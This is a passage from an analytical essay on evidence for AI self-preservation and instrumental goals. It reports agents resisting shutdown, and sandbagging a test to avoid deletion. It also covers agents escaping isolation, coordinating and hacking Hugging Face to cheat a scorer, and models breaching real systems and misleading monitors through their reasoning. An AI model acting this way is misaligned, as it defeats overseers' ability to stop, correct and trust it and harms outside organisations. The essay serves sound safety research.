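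Unfinished work can't explain this, but a wish to survive is not a good explanation either. Both systems were imaginary, and the model switched sides when the prompt gave it the other role. When the researchers used real names and real test scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Either replacement would have ended its use, so the difference looks more like bias toward its own product line. A low self-preservation score can also mislead, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with worse results.

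Zhang and colleagues tested agents that had tools and whose choices had consequences. In 142 scenarios, a simulated person handed an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown, give up computing power or report its own mistake. Across 15 models, agents put themselves first in 26.4% of runs. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This broad measure includes arguing before complying and handing the decision back to the person, which Claude Haiku 5.5 often did. But in 70% of the runs where agents put themselves first, or a little under a fifth of all runs, the step the person needed never happened. The simulated person stayed silent after handing over the decision, and a real person might have got further by repeating the request.

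The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When agents faced permanent deletion, they resisted and cited their own fate in 10% of runs, and resisted and cited the task in 12%. When they faced only a restricted mode, resistance citing their own fate fell to 3%, while resistance citing the task stayed at 12%. When the scenario provided a reliable way to cover the work without the agent, resistance citing the task fell to about 6%, while resistance citing their own fate stayed at 10%. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, but the stated reasons changed as one would expect if the agents had two separate motives.

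Other experiments compare matched pairs of scenarios. In one pair, an agent taking a short knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 5% of runs when the score had no consequences, and in 24% when doing well meant that the operators would replace it and delete its weights. Determination to do well on the test can't explain the increase. This is some of the better evidence for self-preservation, though the agent could also have failed on purpose because that is what a threatened machine would do in a story.

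Concern for others can have a similar effect. A coding agent resisted an order to uninstall itself and delete its memory in 10% of runs. When its memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, the agent resisted in 54% of runs, although telling the person about the notes would have been enough. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models protected other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the human instinct to protect others, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

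### Stop requests in ordinary work

Most of these scenarios centre on the agent's future. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead inserted stop requests into recordings of ordinary programming work, including real developers' sessions. The requests gave reasons such as a cancelled task or an emergency elsewhere. The agent could check whether a request carried its operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any set.

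Without the signature check, the rates were usually much higher. The researchers also planted fake stop requests in files that the agents had to read, where the right response was to carry on. These are the results for four of the models on one set of tasks:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
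| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Of these four models, the two that most often ignored unsigned requests were also the hardest to fool. Some apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who is giving the order, which is a useful trait in an agent that strangers might try to sabotage. Doubt doesn't explain every case, because some agents confirmed the signature and still kept working. Kimi K3 verified one request but postponed the shutdown to submit a repair it had finished. When it received a warning about its computing budget with an instruction to stop, it treated this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

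*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) also found more evidence of models trying to finish tasks than of models trying to preserve themselves. The researchers gave ten models office tasks with an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling the controls that would shut down a long computation. Models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The rate rose from 1.9% to 17.6% when the approved procedure could no longer complete the task. A notice that the agent faced permanent termination made no clear difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models used it less often if it no longer helped with the task. This supports the idea that agents break rules for instrumental reasons, but the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent plans against people.

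### Do models know they are being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may do what the test seems to invite. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it said the situation was a test, but Gemini's suspicion that it was being tested in the maths experiment seems to have encouraged it to look for a way round the shutdown. Researchers therefore can't simply assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate.

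In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B called the scenario a test in their reasoning in at least 95% of runs, yet still put themselves first in 29% and 48% of runs, respectively. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate from 68% to 60%. Awareness of being tested therefore probably wasn't the main cause of the behaviour, though it makes it harder to know what the same models would do outside a test.

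Models are less likely to suspect a test when the task is ordinary. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear remarks about being in a test in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, although a model can suspect a test without writing so. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from a test. The average was 0.79 for stop requests inserted into real developers' sessions and 0.81 for a separate collection of genuine work. By this measure the tests were as realistic as real use, but the high score for genuine work shows that the two models are not very good at recognising it. Their estimates also don't show what the tested models suspected.

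### Can these results support predictions of catastrophe?

Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He denies that this supports the further claim that they will resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons, all based on the maths experiment:

- The models were not doing anything that would cause a catastrophe, or even significant harm.
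- It was one study of one task, which is a poor basis for a broad conclusion.
- After clearer instructions, the problem lay largely with Grok 4, one of thirteen models and one that already had a reputation for being unusually risky.
- Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the behaviour in the models they tested by clarifying the instructions further.

The 2026 experiments weakened the second and third reasons by finding resistance in many kinds of task and in models from several developers. The fourth still has some force because agents usually comply with clear, verified requests, although Biyani and colleagues found exceptions even after agents had confirmed who was asking. The first reason is the strongest. The blackmail study included serious fictional harm, but none of these experiments tested whether a model would ignore an urgent request to stop when continuing would end human control. An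 agent that delays a shutdown to submit a software repair might stop at once if it learned that people were in danger.

Some people reply that the cause of resistance matters little if nobody can stop the system. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that self-preserving behaviour can be a side effect of pursuing ordinary goals, and would be a real problem even without a survival drive. A commenter in the discussion of Google DeepMind's re-run similarly argued that future models wouldn't need a lasting goal of their own, because in each new session they could work out that a shutdown would interfere with their current task. The commenter added that longer tasks would give them more reason to think this way, and that developers could not list every harmful shortcut in a prompt.

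Another commenter answered that it matters a lot whether the goal comes from the prompt. If it does, operators can add a rule that obeying them always comes first, whereas an agent with a goal of its own might ignore the rule. The results so far support this answer for current models, since such rules have greatly reduced resistance. But an agent could also keep its operator from giving the order, by hiding a problem or persuading the operator that nothing is wrong. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that did this would get a perfect score on their test.

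The reply is right about an emergency, when operators need to stop a system whatever its motive. But these experiments measured whether a model cooperated with a shutdown, not whether operators could force one, and operators can still cut the power to a model that refuses. The motive also matters to developers who want the next agent to stop when told. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting an agent instead of deleting it if it resists shutdown for its own sake, and giving it clear priorities and a working backup if it resists for the sake of the task.

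## What the escapes of 2026 show about motive

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had asked for these break-ins or designed the situations to tempt the models, as researchers do in shutdown and blackmail experiments. The incidents are therefore better evidence than those experiments of what agents do when they work for days on hard tasks, but they are harder to interpret because several things went wrong at once.

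### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, formerly ARC Evals, ran the captcha test on GPT-4. Two of its researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the chain of thought.

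OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some got past the technical limits on their access and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

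The models mostly discussed tasks they had never solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. Some may have been impossible, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

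If the agents had simply wanted to escape, those with easy tasks should have been about as interested in getting out as those with impossible ones. Part of the difference may be that an agent with an easy task finishes early and has less time to find a message board. But what the agents did next also suggests that they were trying to pass the test.

Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, that within four hours the agents developed a universal cheat that gave them the flag for any task without a break-in. But after reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they concluded that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flag.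 Instead, they spent days trying to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about it.

METR had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
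| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents had between three and four of these reasons on average. Information about the scorer was labelled as the main reason for about 60% of agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these automated labels closely. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, but the ranking fits the agents' behaviour, because most of the messages before the attack were about tricking the scorer.

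The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. A few agents refused to take part. Others set odd limits on what they would do. For instance, one agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and another vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering (manipulating people), even though both were using a system that agents had already broken into.

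### How training contributed

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the behaviour an extended version of reward hacking. OpenAI's review of a training run that had contributed to the research model supports this description. The company found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to the incident.

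Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI had trained some agents to work together, and it believes they generalised from this to contacting agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

A trend within one training run can't show what caused the attack. Anthropic later came closer to a controlled comparison by building a simplified simulation of the attack, in which an agent could find the flag only by attacking a copy of Hugging Face. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested attacked the copy. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in settings that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did.

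This is good evidence that learning to cheat can make a model willing to attack an outsider. It isn't evidence of a lasting goal, because the attack was still a way of getting the flag. The result also makes it less likely that every sufficiently capable model would have behaved as OpenAI's did, although the simulation was much simpler than the real events and had no crowd of live agents urging one another on.

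### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some agents risked or ended their own runs to help the others. Submitting an answer was the only way an agent could learn how the scorer worked, but it ended the agent's run, so the group recruited volunteers to submit and send back whatever they could. Others agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make their own tasks impossible. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath".

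An agent that valued its own continuation above everything else would not volunteer for an experiment that would end its run. But the sacrifices are weaker evidence of devotion to the group, because many volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway. Suppose an experiment would end an agent's run but raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 others, which is three extra passes on average. If the agent has a chance *q* of passing by itself and values another agent's pass *w* times as much as its own, it should volunteer when 3*w* is greater than *q*. With a 50% chance of passing, it would have to give each other agent's pass about 17% of the weight it gives its own. With a 2% chance, less than 1% is enough. These numbers are invented, but one agent reasoned in much the same way: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

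Others put their own tasks first. The agent that first proposed collecting information from the scorer removed its own device for doing so minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high. Another hesitated to give up its remaining computing budget, then decided to keep its promise. Neither choice supports a strong conclusion, because ending a run stops one conversation and leaves the model's weights untouched. These agents never faced the permanent deletion that made some models resist in the shutdown experiments.

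The sacrifices also don't fit Carlsmith's picture of a model that seeks only a high score for itself, since such a model would have no reason to spend its last actions on other agents' scores. The agents may have treated the group's success as their own because of their training in teamwork, or because they were nearly all copies of one model. One researcher told METR that such training could explain why the agents accepted assignments from one another, but investigating this was outside the agreed scope.

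### Was this instrumental convergence?

The agents had hundreds of different programs to break into, yet they collected many of the same things: internet access, passwords, information and control over shared computers. According to OpenAI, some stopped considering what would help with their own task and gathered whatever might be useful to the group. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. This behavior looks a lot like instrumental convergence, and it fits Omohundro's expectation that an intelligent system will treat a barrier as one more problem to solve.

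However, Bostrom's thesis is about agents with very different final goals, and these agents were all trying to get a pass from the same scorer. Their behaviour shows that access is useful for cheating in a test, which is much narrower than the claim that it is useful for almost any goal. The agents also shared their training, so if it had given the research model a habit of probing its surroundings, hundreds of copies would have that habit whatever their goals were. The 700 attackers therefore provide far less support for the thesis than 700 independent cases would.

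If an agent is following a calculated plan rather than a habit, it should stop when the behaviour is no longer useful. The evidence is mixed. One agent, which coordinated much of the cheating, hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the machines running its test. It sent other agents to find out and seemed to lose interest when they found no connection, though its run ended soon afterwards and may have run out of budget. By contrast, the agent that achieved the most important break-in at Hugging Face wanted to look through old records even if every attempt in them had failed, partly to "help broader ecosystem". METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them.

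The incident also showed that an agent can take on a goal from another agent, a source the classic argument doesn't mention. One agent had stopped before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face because its instructions didn't cover doing so. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. It had accepted an order from an agent with no right to give one, rather than working out from its own goal that it needed more power.

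In this incident, the agents thus sought access as a means to an end, which counts against the view that they will do so only if asked. In Thorstad's terms, it is evidence for goal pursuit in one unusual setting, but not for catastrophic goal pursuit. Nothing in the transcripts suggests that the agents wanted to rule anyone. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether they would have done something worse under other circumstances.

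### Anthropic's two explanations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents, which it described in July. It found a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden flag on a fictional target. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
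|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Part of an elaborate simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its own target had shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and changed user records | A real company taking part in the exercise |
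| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's system after it had failed to abort its task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributes the first three cases mainly to false beliefs. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (a harness is the software around a model). It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real company.

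In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It now identified two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm.

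Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. At one point it noted that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but a moment later it decided that it was probably in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions.

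That gap somewhat overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had not seen the earlier context, and even an honest reasoner who has been told there is no internet will need more evidence to conclude that there is. Other results are harder to excuse. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when told that its operators would not read the answer. When it admitted possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it went back to complete confidence that it was in a simulation 56% of the time, and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

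### Changing the evidence and running it again

Anthropic also tested the explanations by resampling. Its researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in its transcript, altered what it had just seen or written, and recorded what it did next. If a belief was driving the model's behaviour, changing the belief should change the behaviour.

| Model and change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5: stronger hints that the target is real | It acknowledged this possibility 88% of the time instead of 11%, but took the harmful step about as often, in roughly 45% of runs |
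| Mythos 5: a plain statement that the target is on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| Opus 4.7: a record showing that the company is real | It acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7: a notice on the company's system forbidding access | It acted in 23% of runs, mostly just reading |
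| Opus 4.7: a note from the operator forbidding access | It never acted |

Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, so more proof made no difference. Whether it thought it had permission did matter, and its fault was that it almost never questioned this on its own.

The hints changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. This counts heavily against the July explanation, because a model that continued only because it was sure it was in a simulation should have become more cautious as it became less sure. But the model wasn't indifferent to real harm, since the plain statement stopped it. Real harm seems to have mattered enough for it to stop once the conclusion was unavoidable, but not enough for it to check for itself whether the harm was real.

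The internal research model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, turned out to be unusual. When researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real.

A model's own recent activity could also outweigh an instruction. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that it must not touch anything outside its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read. Three turns after the reminder, it stopped 40% of the time.

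Some of the models tried to give up when they could not reach their targets. The early version of Opus 4.6 had made its target unreachable by mistake, so it tried to end the task. The command failed because of another configuration error, and the model tried seven more times during the run. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to end its task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This is some of the clearest evidence about motive in any of the incidents, because an agent that wanted freedom, or simply to keep running, would not repeatedly try to end its task.

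To measure how common such behaviour was, Anthropic simulated similar exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often they would do this in real use.

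The same pattern appeared outside cybersecurity. In ordinary programming tasks that could be completed only by testing or breaking the limits of the environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Mythos 5.1 was the newest and most capable of the three, so the tendency doesn't simply grow with capability.

Anthropic thinks one cause was its decision to remove some impossible tasks from Mythos 5's training. These tasks rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version on them but left them out of a second, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake, and in a later experiment, a version trained on more of them showed less biased reasoning.

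Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Because the company was assessing its own models, an independent check matters, and Anthropic gave METR wide access to investigate, initially for eight weeks. The finding about goals doesn't cover an incident that AISI had reported while testing Mythos 5, which Anthropic planned to assess separately. AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* lists that incident as one in which agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

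### An engineering failure or a warning?

One reading of these events is that people failed to do their jobs. OpenAI ran the test without the protections it gives its customers. In a test it built after the incident, using ChatGPT's usual prompt and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation need not stop. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in July didn't know how significant this was.

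Anthropic's case is even simpler, since properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that the events were mainly security failures, and Singh's complaint that talk of rogue agents hides a company's responsibility. The agents behaved so badly in these tests in particular because people had given them instructions to hack, tasks that might be impossible, large budgets and no good way to stop.

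Those who favor the other reading accept nearly all of this but see the incidents as a warning precisely because the agents had no wish for freedom. The agents were only trying to pass a test, yet they worked around technical controls, recruited one another and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. In OpenAI's account, ordinary training also reinforced rule-breaking that nobody wanted, which is a small example of how the loss of control that Cotra warned of in 2022 might begin. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and Anthropic uses the same phrase about its own.

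The first reading is the better guide to preventing a repeat. But the agents' motives still matter, because in OpenAI's case the technical limits existed and the agents worked to defeat them. A large reduction in bad behaviour per agent also may not reduce risk by as much. Suppose that 5% of 20,000 agents would look for a way round their limits, and safeguards reduce that to 0.05%. Ten agents would still do so, and at OpenAI the main message board began with a single agent asking for help. Monitoring would need to catch that first agent before its discovery reached the rest.

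The second reading is right that a catastrophe would not require a machine that wants to be free, but it is less convincing as evidence that a catastrophe is coming. The Claude models mostly stopped when somebody told them plainly that they were attacking a real system or had no permission. When Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out, some noted that their passwords had stopped working and decided to wait, though others then attacked OpenAI's own network. These incidents show that an agent can do serious damage before anybody realises it needs to be stopped, but they do not resemble a long campaign to keep power from people trying to take it back.

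### How far written reasoning reveals a motive

Most of the evidence about these motives comes from the models' chains of thought, and in the OpenAI case there is some reason to trust that reasoning. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and although at least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading it, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. METR also found little reasoning about deceiving humans, as opposed to automatic checks, but could not rule out that its searches had missed some.

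Mythos 5's reasoning was much less reliable. It misled Anthropic's first investigation and would have misled one of the company's automated monitors. When the monitor could read the reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify them as posing no real risk. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

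Asking a model to explain its actions afterwards has similar problems. In 75% of cases, Opus 4.7 said that it had authorisation, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that it had none. The first answer may have been sincere, careless or convenient, and we can't tell which from the wording alone. Anthropic also translated Mythos 5's internal activity into text. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation, the translation suggested that the environment was real. But this method can produce false details, and Anthropic considers the result only weak evidence that the model knew more than it wrote.

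Written reasoning may also become less informative. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. If so, investigators will have to rely more on changing a model's situation and watching what it does, as Anthropic did with its edited transcripts. Such tests require access to the model. METR could not run them on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.
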